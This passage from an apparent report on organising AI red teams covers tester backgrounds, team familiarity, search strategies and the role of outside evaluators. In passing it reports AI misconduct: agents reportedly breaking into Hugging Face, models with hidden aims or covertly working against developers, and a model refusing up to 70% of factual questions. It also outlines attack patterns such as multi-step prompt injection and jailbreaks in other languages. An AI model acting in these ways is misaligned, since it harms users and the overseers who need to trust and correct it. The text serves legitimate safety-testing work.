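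This is the best evidence here that background affects recognition, but some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations, because insiders and outsiders mostly graded different ones. Insiders alone graded 59% of the conversations about particular groups, outsiders alone graded 24%, and both graded the remaining 17%. A stronger test would have both groups grade every conversation.

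Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that race, gender and region influence how people judge objectionable content. One of these studies produced DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for studying how diverse raters evaluate the safety of conversations with AI.

Background explains only part of the disagreement between graders. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some graders thought a story containing a stereotype broke the rule, while others thought it merely described prejudice. When two graders differed widely, a third person read both explanations before judging. This allows a minority view to be considered rather than outvoted, but it slows grading.

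A grader who flags more outputs is not necessarily more accurate. One tester in Singapore flagged an answer because the model suggested only cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA doubted that this was a failure, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Some testers also forced the model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have picked whichever group came first, which could easily be checked by reversing the order.

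### Trying different attacks

The evidence that background changes attacks is weaker. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, attackers from the targeted group got the model to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for other attackers. They got it to break the specific rule they had been told to break in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other attackers. Neither difference was statistically significant.

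These results don't rule out an effect. The instructions told everyone which group to target, which gave outsiders an idea they might not have had themselves. The comparison also used success rates, and insiders and outsiders could have succeeded equally often with quite different stereotypes. A developer would then have gained from having both groups.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how people use their own experience. The participants were 20 students and graduates of Korean universities outside the Seoul area, which are derogatorily called *jibangdae*. Many Koreans regard graduates of these universities as less able, and employers sometimes discriminate against them. After 20 minutes of training, the participants had 45 minutes to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to express this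 prejudice. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

Several participants based attacks on their own experiences. One was a private tutor whose older friends had told him that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and then gossips about the tutor on the phone. Others asked follow-up questions when an answer felt like a slight they had experienced before. In a long conversation, therefore, the harms that testers recognise can also affect which attack they try next.

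The participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions, but the study included no outsiders for comparison. The participants also judged their own success and chose which chatbot to attack. Five of the six strategies in the results were already among the six kinds of prompt template that the researchers had supplied, and the only new one was pushing a conversation towards harsher language. Lived experience seems to have contributed mainly scenes and details. This would add few failure modes if the organiser counts them by method, but could add many if the organiser counts them by subject.

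Background can also influence which harms a team decides to test for, before anyone writes a prompt. IMDA started from a widely used benchmark of social biases relevant to English speakers in the United States, then asked participants which biases mattered most in their countries. The Indian participants added caste, which was not among the American categories. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country often works against young people. A team without these participants could still have tested for caste or age, but might not have thought to do so in the same way.

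Local knowledge probably matters most when testers behave like ordinary users. IMDA told its testers to avoid hacking and to write normal requests, and 86% of the accepted failures took only one prompt. Adversarial Nibbler, a 2023 text-to-image challenge run by Parrish, Kirk and colleagues, also looked for harmful outputs from seemingly innocent requests. In such tests, thinking of a realistic request and noticing what is wrong with the result is probably harder than defeating a safeguard.

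| Exercise | Testers | Material | Comparison between testers of different backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | 225 attackers | 8,360 conversations | Yes, for both attacking and grading |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 82 attempts | None |
| IMDA, in person | 54 | 2,209 flagged answers | None |
| IMDA, online | 308 | 3,104 flagged answers | None |

### Testing in other languages

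Language is the most obviously useful part of a person's background in red teaming. Someone who speaks only English can't easily write natural requests in Thai or judge the replies. The Singapore experts tested models in English and in a language of their region. Graders accepted 408 of the testers' 829 flags on English answers (49%) and 927 of their 1,380 flags on answers in regional languages (67%).

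IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English, but warned that testers' language skills could have influenced the result. The comparison has two further problems. First, the percentages are shares of flagged answers, so they measure how often graders agreed with testers. Nobody can calculate how often the models failed without a count of all their answers. Second, staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers, while a native-level speaker from each country graded the others. Those speakers may have recognised more bias, or they may just have been more lenient.

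Even fluent graders found the work difficult. They had to label borderline answers either "harmful" or "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale. IMDA concluded that annotation was the hardest part of the project and that more than one person should have reviewed each regional-language answer. An organiser who recruits attackers in nine languages therefore also needs to budget for graders in all nine.

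The next Singapore challenge moved from bias to a technical problem, whether AI applications would leak data. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the organisers again found greater weaknesses in regional languages than in English. Safeguards that appeared robust in English could fail when users switched language or script, or used local slang.

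The languages testers speak can affect which failures they find, even failures that anyone could recognise, such as a leaked password. If a safeguard blocks a request in English but allows it in Vietnamese, a Vietnamese speaker can find a technical failure that an equally skilled English speaker would miss. This advantage comes from knowing the language, so someone from another country who had learned Vietnamese well might have it too. Machine translation could also help testers attack in many languages they don't speak, although it would be less reliable for slang.

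### What the work costs testers

Asking people to red-team a model for prejudice against their own group can hurt them. Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the 45-minute task. The effect sizes below are average changes in standard deviations, where 0.5 is considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
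| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 participants had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some believed the chatbot's answers reflected what society secretly thought of them. One participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot agree that he was inferior.

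Most participants nevertheless said they would like to take part again, and 14 found the session too short. They felt proud of their successes and hoped their work would protect others. However, the researchers had screened out seven of the 117 applicants because of possible trauma symptoms. They also monitored distress during the session, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early and offered free counselling afterwards. People doing the same work every day without these protections might fare much worse, but the study did not follow anyone over time.

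The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from seeing prejudice against one's own group and how much came from handling offensive material of any kind. We also can't separate the effect of writing attacks from the effect of reading the answers. If writing attacks is more distressing, people outside the group could write them and members of the group could grade a sample of the results. Kim and colleagues also suggest treating safe answers as achievements, so that testers have something to look for besides insults.

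### Coverage, legitimacy and technical failures

People who want red teams to include members from many backgrounds make two arguments. The first concerns coverage, since a homogeneous team will miss harms outside its members' experience. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, comparable to a physician's or a fact-checker's. The second concerns legitimacy, since the people an output insults or misrepresents have more right than others to decide whether it is harmful. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that the choice of testers determines whose values become the standard.

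The legitimacy argument doesn't depend on how many failures each group finds. A developer could still have good reason to let insiders decide disputed cases even if insiders and outsiders flagged the same number of answers. But the argument applies most naturally to harms that are partly a matter of judgement, and it supports having insiders grade answers and write the rules at least as much as it supports having them attack the model.

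A sceptic can accept all this for social harms and still doubt that demographic diversity helps to find technical ones. The background of the person reading a transcript doesn't change whether an AI agent followed an instruction hidden in an email, or whether an answer would help someone break into a server. The sceptic can add that insiders were not significantly better attackers even on social harms, and that demographic diversity had no stronger link with performance in complex or creative work. On this view, a developer looking for technical failures should select directly for different methods and skills.

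The sceptic's position fits the evidence better if "background" means gender, age or ethnicity than if it includes language, because language seems to affect technical failures too. But failing to show an effect is weak evidence that there is none, since none of these studies compared the technical failures found by people of different backgrounds. Someone's upbringing might lead them to try a different scam or way of flattering a chatbot, and nobody has checked how often this happens.

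A fairly simple experiment could resolve much of the disagreement. An organiser would recruit testers from two backgrounds and match them on their results in a trial. Each tester would work alone, attacking the same model with equal time, pay and instructions. Half the tasks would cover social harms and half technical ones. Graders from both backgrounds would read every transcript without knowing who wrote the attacks, and sort the failures into categories fixed in advance.

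The organiser could then pair the results on paper, as Littlewood and colleagues did with code readers and test runners. If mixed pairs found more technical failure modes than pairs from a single background, that would count against the sceptic. If they found more failures only among social harms, that would support the narrower view. If mixed pairs did no better under any single set of graders, but graders from the two backgrounds recognised different failures, diversifying the graders would help more than diversifying the attackers.

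A second round could give outsiders a good translation tool and a short briefing on local stereotypes, written by insiders. If the outsiders then found the same failures as the insiders, the gap in the first round would have come from knowledge that people can share, and a small team could cover many backgrounds by consulting people from each. If the gap remained, the case for having those people do the attacking themselves would be much stronger.

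## Working together or apart, with familiar colleagues or strangers

Testers can learn from each other through a short briefing, a shared log or years of working together. What they learn may help them finish a difficult attack, but it may also lead them all to search the same places. An organiser therefore has to decide whether to recruit people who already know each other, and how much testers should share once the exercise starts. Most of the evidence on both decisions comes from studies of programmers, scientists, game designers and students, so it applies to AI red teams only by analogy.

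### What familiar teams do better

Team familiarity is how much the members of a team have worked with one another before. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, measured it at an Indian software company as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together. For a team of n people, this is

(total number of earlier collaborations, added up over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

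A team of four has six pairs. If two of those pairs have shared three projects each and the other four pairs have shared none, the team's familiarity is 6/6 = 1, the same as if every pair had shared one project.

Teams whose members were more familiar with each other performed better, while members' years at the company had no consistent link with performance. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) reports that across 1,004 projects, a 50% rise in familiarity was associated with 19% fewer software defects and 30% less deviation from budget.

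*Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* (Huckman and Staats, 2011) studied a larger set of the company's projects and found more mixed results.

| Outcome | Change when familiarity rises by one standard deviation | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, relative to the estimate | 2.9 percentage points lower | Strong |
| Defects in the customer's tests | About 22% fewer | Weak |
| Delivery on schedule | No significant change | None |

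The saving in effort is modest compared with the variation across projects, which had a standard deviation of about 19 points. These are correlations, but managers at the company did not pick their own teams, which makes it less likely that good engineers sought each other out. On average, only about a quarter of the pairs on a team had worked together before, so the results show the value of some familiarity over none but are weak evidence about teams that have stayed together for years.

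Familiarity helps partly because people learn who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. A project manager at the company described a team that needed a backup function and found that one member had already built a tool for it for another customer. If nobody had mentioned it in front of him, someone might have written the same code again. In a red team, a tester with a half-working attack might remember that a colleague once wrote a program for hiding instructions in spreadsheets. Familiar colleagues also share a vocabulary, trust each other more and know when to interrupt.

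These benefits seem to depend on how people got to know each other. *Unpacking Team Familiarity* reports that familiarity gained in the same location helped software teams significantly more than familiarity gained at a distance. But in the 2011 study, familiarity did not help teams cope when customers changed their requirements during a project. A red team faces a similar disruption whenever a developer replaces the model or repairs a weakness.

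Some popular evidence that familiar teams perform better is weaker than it looks. Huckman and Staats cite research in which 73% of commercial aviation incidents happened on a crew's first day of flying together, but that figure is hard to interpret without the share of all flights that have such crews. They also cite a NASA study with a fairer comparison, in which tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not. Even that finding may not apply to red teams, which are often looking for the unexpected, because safe flying depends on people doing what is expected.

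### When familiarity makes people less inventive

Huckman and Staats acknowledge that much of the research covers fairly routine work, and that new voices might matter more in creative tasks. The review *Team familiarity* (2022) similarly argues that familiarity suits structured work but may be less effective for innovation.

Georgia Tech's *The Paradox of Familiarity* describes a study of 752 video games, by Ramachandran, Tereyagoglu and Unal, that compares the two kinds of work within a single project. Familiarity among designers, who invent a game's content, reduced sales by 15.4%. Familiarity among coordinators, who fit the pieces together, raised sales by 9.1%. Designers who were familiar with each other also produced fewer features, and Ramachandran suggests that they slip into shared assumptions and recycle old ideas without noticing. The number of features is more relevant to a red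 team than sales, though a feature is still very different from a failure mode.

The best causal evidence comes from competitive video gaming, where chance decides which professional players are placed together on some temporary teams. *Roadmap or Compass* uses this random assignment, together with unexpected changes to the game, to separate the effects of two kinds of shared history. Players who had worked together in closely interdependent roles did better when the game was familiar and worse when it had changed. Players whose earlier roles were less interdependent did slightly better in the familiar game and much better in the changed one. Apparently, close partners keep using routines that no longer fit, while players who worked together less closely retain mainly the ability to communicate. By analogy, two testers who have spent a year perfecting one style of attack together may struggle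 more with a new model than two who have worked on different attacks in the same office.

Several studies find that a moderate amount of familiarity is best. Xie, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *The curvilinear relationship between team familiarity and team innovation*, examined 68,933 research and development teams in electrical engineering. Innovation was highest in moderately familiar teams and lower at both extremes. *Transactive memory systems and team innovation* studied 124 technical research teams, measuring innovation by patents, and found the same pattern for how well members knew who knew what. Teams can therefore have too much of this knowledge, perhaps because people stop looking beyond the usual expert.

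*Team formation and team impact* (Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2022) measures a team's freshness, the share of its working relationships that are new. Across more than 43 million scientific publications, citations rose with freshness up to a point and then fell. Among small teams, however, fresher ones received fewer citations. A red team of three or four strangers may therefore be a worse idea than a team of 15 with many new members, although citations measure influence rather than the number of different discoveries.

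Boekhout, Heemskerk and colleagues (2025), in *Freshness, Persistence and Success of Scientific Teams*, cite earlier research in which fresh teams produced more original papers. They followed about ten million groups of scientists who published together repeatedly, and found that a group's chance of writing a paper among the 1% most cited in its field declined after its second year. They conclude that freshness drives success more than persistence does. However, they also argue that groups stay together because of early success. If so, early hits would be common among lasting groups even if familiarity did no harm, so the decline is weak evidence that familiarity makes a team's work worse.

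Their other results are more useful to an organiser. Groups did better when their members also collaborated with outsiders, and had their first hit sooner when some members had already worked together. These findings support building a team in which a few people have worked together before, and regularly bringing in new people.

The earlier example with type A and type B testers shows how much convergence can reduce what a team finds. Two A testers and one B tester can expect to find 5.85 of ten failure modes. If the B tester sees the others' early successes and adopts their methods, the team becomes three A testers, who can expect to find only 5.25, even though a type A tester finds more alone than a type B tester does.

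### What happens when people look for ideas together

Experiments on brainstorming test whether people produce more ideas in conversation or alone. Researchers usually compare an interacting team with a "nominal group", the same number of people working alone. They then combine the nominal group's lists and count each repeated idea once, as an organiser would count the failure modes found by parallel testers, who search separately and pool their findings later.

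*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 earlier experiments comparing groups that brainstormed together with nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas combined. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 experiments, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. In the paper's own first experiment, the average idea was about equally good whether people worked together or alone, but people working alone had so many more ideas that their combined lists also contained more good ones.

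Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. People might try less hard when nobody can tell who contributed what, they might fear criticism, or they might lose ideas while waiting for others to finish speaking. The first two had some effect, but waiting mattered most. To isolate the effect of waiting, Diehl and Stroebe put four students in separate rooms and asked them for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. In some conditions, lights showed when a student was talking, and the others had to wait until the lights went off.

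| Condition | Different ideas per group of four |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, must wait, can hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, must wait, can't hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on display but no need to wait | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Each figure averages only three groups, but the gap between the conditions with and without waiting is large. The students weren't short of time, since the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that waiting to voice an idea disrupts the thinking that would produce the next one.

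*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), confirmed that interacting groups generally produce fewer and worse ideas than the same number of people working alone. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a recorder rather than writing them down.

These results are a good reason not to start a red-teaming exercise with a group call in which 12 people take turns suggesting attacks. They are a weaker reason to avoid a shared written log, where everyone can type at once. Diehl and Stroebe did not test a condition where people could both follow the others' ideas and contribute whenever they liked, so we can't tell from their experiment whether such a log helps or hurts.

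Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich compared groups that worked together throughout with "hybrid" groups, whose members worked alone first, in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, the hybrid groups had more ideas, and better ones on average. Accounts of the study differ about which approach is better for finding the single best idea. The same article quotes Girotra as recommending pure group brainstorming, while Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* presents time alone as the key to exceptional ideas. A team trying to cover many failure modes can mostly ignore that disagreement, because it needs many different findings more than one outstanding one.

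### Whether meetings find more software faults

Software inspections are a closer match for red teaming, because the participants look for faults. Traditionally, several people read a document or code alone and then meet to go through it together. In 1993, Lawrence Votta, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked whether the meeting was worth holding. In the inspections he studied, participants found only about 4% of the faults during the meetings, and arranging the meetings delayed the work.

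Porter, Votta and Basili followed this with controlled experiments, published in 1995, in which teams inspected software requirements. Teams found a few new faults in meetings, but failed to record at least as many that a member had already found alone. In 1997, Porter and Johnson compared two further experiments and found that teams that met did not detect significantly more faults than people who worked separately and had their reports pooled. The meetings did help to weed out false alarms.

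For a red team, this suggests that meetings are better for checking findings than for making them. A physician and a security specialist who discuss a doubtful transcript may well reach a sounder verdict than either would alone. But Terwiesch warns in the MIT Sloan article that people in groups tend to agree with the boss. Graders could reduce this problem by writing down their verdicts before they talk. Someone should also keep the individual reports, so that findings nobody mentions in the meeting aren't lost.

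The inspection results may not apply to attacks that take many steps. A reader can usually spot a fault in a document alone, so a second person has little to build on.

### How fast communication can end a search too soon

Theorists have used simulated networks to study what happens when people share results while they search. In a 2007 model by Lazer and Friedman, each person holds a possible solution to a complicated problem. In every round, people look at the solutions of those they are connected to. Anyone who sees a better solution copies it, and anyone who doesn't tries a small random change to their own and keeps it if it helps.

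When everyone is connected to everyone else, the best early solution spreads almost at once. The whole group then makes small improvements to it and gets stuck when no small change helps. When people are connected only to a few neighbours, a good solution spreads slowly, and those who haven't yet heard of it keep developing their own, some of which may turn out better. The well-connected group therefore does better at first, but the sparsely connected one does better in the end, provided the problem is hard enough to have many dead ends. Slow communication has no such advantage on a simple problem, where small improvements always lead to the best solution.

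The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect for a different reason in models he published in 2007 and 2010. The scientists in his models choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better, without knowing that it is. In each round, they use whichever they believe is better and share the results with their contacts. A run of bad luck can make the new treatment look worse. If everyone hears about those results, they may all abandon the new treatment, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparse network, where scientists have few contacts, some miss the discouraging news and continue testing. Sparse networks therefore reach the right answer more often, but take longer.

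This could happen in a red team. Suppose a new kind of attack works on 15% of attempts, and testers give up on it if their first ten attempts all fail. If one tester tries the attack and tells the others to forget it after ten failures, the team has about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of losing a useful method. If three testers each try it before comparing notes, the chance that all three give up is about 0.8%, but this takes up to 20 extra attempts.

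Neither model shows that less communication is always better. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can also preserve variety, but that combining stubbornness with sparse communication can delay agreement for too long. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed that sparse communication helps in Zollman's model only when learning is difficult, such as when there are few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the treatments. Real people also behave differently from simulated ones. In an experiment Mason and Watts published in 2012, volunteers searched for oil in an online game, and well-connected groups did better even on a complicated map.

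In both models, as in Hong and Page's, the group is looking for one best answer. A red team looking for many failure modes loses more when everyone copies the same method, but testers who hear about a discovery can also avoid repeating it. Whether they copy each other or try something new probably depends on what the organiser rewards.

### Long attacks and new kinds of attack

AI red-teaming exercises vary widely in how much contact they allow between testers. Feffer and colleagues found exercises ranging from live events in one place to small tasks that people complete separately at different times. Their own experiment varied only the instructions, not the amount of contact. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 worked alone, and the clinicians who tested ChatGPT worked in teams, but neither exercise had a comparison group that worked the other way. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar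 testers to share their work or to work alone, and would count failure modes rather than successful attacks.

Without such a comparison, the likely effect of sharing depends on the kind of failure. Suppose an attack on an AI agent has several steps, such as getting it to read a hidden instruction, open a private file and send the contents to a stranger. Each tester is good at one step, with a 30% chance of working it out, and has a 5% chance of working out each of the others. The calculation below assumes that there are as many testers as steps, that each is good at a different step, and that all the chances are independent.

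| Steps in the attack | Chance that someone completes it alone | Chance if testers share every step they work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 3% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5% |

Sharing makes no difference to a one-step attack, but for a three-step attack it raises the chance of success more than twentyfold. The figures in the table depend on testers recognising useful partial results and reporting them. Many exercises accept only complete successes, so the tester who got the agent to open the file would have nothing to submit, and nobody else could build on that result.

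Early sharing is riskier when the team is looking for new kinds of failure. Someone who has just watched a colleague break a model with a fictional scene will find it hard not to think of fictional scenes. The network models and the research on familiar designers both suggest that this could narrow the search. Early sharing also distorts estimates of what the team has missed.

### Searching apart, then pooling, then building

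An organiser can get some of both benefits by having testers first search alone, then pool what they have found, and finally develop the most promising findings together.

In the first stage, testers work alone on a fixed version of the model. They also log partial successes and failed ideas, and nobody sees anyone else's log. This stage can also serve as the regimented search needed to estimate coverage. Research on brainstorming and inspection supports it most directly, and the network models help to explain why it preserves variety. Familiarity helps little here because the testers don't need to coordinate, and old colleagues may search in similar ways. The organiser should favour people with different methods, including some who have never worked with the others. Testers should still report dangerous findings straight to the developer, who can act on them without telling the other testers.

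In the second stage, a small group merges the logs, sorts the findings into failure modes and estimates how many the team has missed. Most of this should happen in writing. The inspection studies suggest saving meetings for disputed cases, where discussion can remove false alarms. The work resembles that of the coordinators in the video-game study, so it suits people who know each other well. They should also list partial successes, because the next stage builds on them.

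In the third stage, testers form small teams around findings that seem worth extending. One team might try to turn a brief lapse into a complete attack, while another tests whether a trick that worked in a chat also works on an agent with access to email. Evidence from software teams supports putting some familiar colleagues together, and the gaming study suggests choosing people who know each other but have no fixed joint routines. The results of the hybrid groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment support doing separate work before joint work, although those groups were producing ideas rather than attacking anything.

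| Stage | Best evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Search apart | Brainstorming and inspection experiments | Short tasks that one person can complete alone |
| Pool | Inspection experiments, for removing false alarms | Groups may defer to a senior member |
| Build together | Studies of familiar software teams | The software teams built products and did not look for failures |

A team with several weeks could repeat the cycle. A 2018 experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer supports alternating between separate and shared work. They gave groups of three a series of route-planning problems. Groups whose members saw each other's answers only occasionally did about as well on average as groups in constant contact, and found the best routes about as often as people working separately. Bringing in a few new testers each cycle would also keep the team from settling into one way of attacking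 the model.

None of this research shows how long each stage should last. Testers may do better to share from the start if a release is only a day away, since the well-connected groups in Lazer and Friedman's model led early on, or if the developer already knows which failure it fears and wants to find out how far an attacker could take it. With more time and a broader brief, the first separate stage should probably continue until most testers have run out of their own ideas, because they can't easily forget each other's ideas once they have seen them.

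## Company staff and outside evaluators

Testers on a company's staff have usually worked with the model and with each other. They know how the company trained it and which weaknesses earlier versions had. Outsiders have to learn this in a few weeks, if the company shares the information, but they may question things that everyone inside takes for granted. They may also have less reason to stop looking for problems when a release date approaches. The evidence on what each group contributes comes mostly from companies' own accounts and from a few exercises in which outsiders checked internal work. None of those exercises was a controlled comparison.

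### What each side can see

Knowing a model well helps most with elicitation. An AI agent's results depend on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts. An outsider whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. Results also depend on the token budget. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models.

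That guidance is useful for measuring what a model can do, but outsiders looking for new failure modes should probably work without it for the first few days, for the same reason that testers should search separately before sharing their findings.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. In one auditing experiment at Anthropic, the team that lacked the training data was the only one that failed to find the model's hidden aim.

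Outsiders may also arrive too late. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine just by talking to the model. Apollo does external testing itself and so has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

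A small example with invented numbers shows how much access matters. Suppose a model has ten failure modes. Each employee finds any of the first eight with probability 0.5 but never finds the last two, because everyone at the company assumes that part of the system is safe. An outsider with good access finds any of the ten with probability 0.3. Two employees working separately both miss each of the first eight with probability 0.25. The next tester therefore adds:

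| Next tester | Modes 1–8 | Modes 9–10 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third employee | 8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Outsider with good access | 8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Outsider with poor access (probability 0.1) | 8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.4 |

The outsider is the better choice only if the probability stays above 0.25. A company that gives outsiders three days with the public version may wrongly conclude that outsiders have little to offer.

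### How companies choose outsiders

OpenAI starts from a threat model, as it explains in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Its staff consider what the new model can probably do, what went wrong with earlier models and how people might use this one. They then rank the areas to test and recruit people with relevant expertise, who might include natural scientists, security specialists and people who know a region's politics or language. They also decide which version the testers will see. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal new dangers, but not gaps in safeguards added later.

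Testers receive an interface, instructions and a format for their reports. Staff then decide whether each reported example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and can turn the results into automated tests. For its o1 models, OpenAI had outside testers examine resistance to jailbreaks, the handling of prompts about planning real-world attacks, the natural sciences, and AI research and development.

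This order makes sense for known risks, but it lets the company's blind spots affect whom it recruits. Outsiders can refine or widen the priorities only after insiders have set them and the company has recruited people to fit them. A company could reduce this problem by asking two or three outsiders to write their own threat models before they see the internal one. OpenAI does not report comparing groups chosen by its method with groups chosen another way.

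Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part of the programme gives unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The University of Washington and New York University received $25,000 each. If the other 16 received the same, the total would be $450,000. The recipients owe Microsoft no product or result, which protects their independence, but the gifts don't buy a test of any Microsoft model.

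The other part of EXTRA is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own red-teaming exercises. Microsoft wants them to add knowledge of particular kinds of attack, languages, cultures or technical fields that its staff may not fully cover. Microsoft calls outside expertise essential in many cases, but its announcement includes no test results and does not give the network's size.

A company can also choose good outsiders and then limit their part in the judgement. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Google DeepMind paid its outside testers for their time and received their analyses and raw data. Google DeepMind's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Outsiders can still contribute new attacks under this arrangement, but insiders decide what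 counts as a serious failure. Another company, xAI, told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so nobody else can assess their qualifications.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for using outside evaluators, which include confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing expertise. These purposes call for different people. A virologist on the company's payroll can supply missing expertise but is a poor choice for confirming the company's claim that its model is safe.

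### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outsiders examine models and procedures from inside the company, as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including how tests can mislead. They also need to be independent, and so should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and gave its team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

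OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For example, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the agreed access.

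These arrangements give outsiders more freedom to publish than the contract excerpts OpenAI released a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier terms for outside assessors | Early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards | OpenAI must approve it in writing |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did so |
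| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Evaluators with deeper access can end up relying on confidential evidence that readers can't check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

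### What outsiders have added

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Because the testers on both sides were experts at building and testing models, the exercise comes closer than most to isolating the value of having a team with different assumptions test a model.

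Much of what OpenAI learned from Anthropic's tests of its models repeated its internal findings. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, held up well in difficult situations, which was similar to OpenAI's own earlier results. The weaknesses Anthropic found, such as cooperation with misuse, generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. Some of Anthropic's scenarios, including those on whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and spirituality and gratitude, went beyond OpenAI's usual tests. OpenAI valued these mainly as confirmation that its models behaved well in less conventional settings. OpenAI's summary doesn't include any type of failure that was entirely new to the company.

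Attacks developed against one model are a limited test of another. For one test, human red-teamers had worked out long conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their operators' instructions, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to Claude. The two Claude models did even better than o3. OpenAI expected this because the attackers had designed the messages for its own models. Such a replay can show whether old attacks transfer, but not what the same red-teamers would have found if they had spent their time adapting to Claude.

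OpenAI also found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of questions in tests of whether models invent facts. Its report does not show whether Anthropic already knew this. In an account quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argues that no single team can explore every useful idea for an evaluation. That seems right, but the exercise would have tested the claim better if each company had listed its known failures beforehand.

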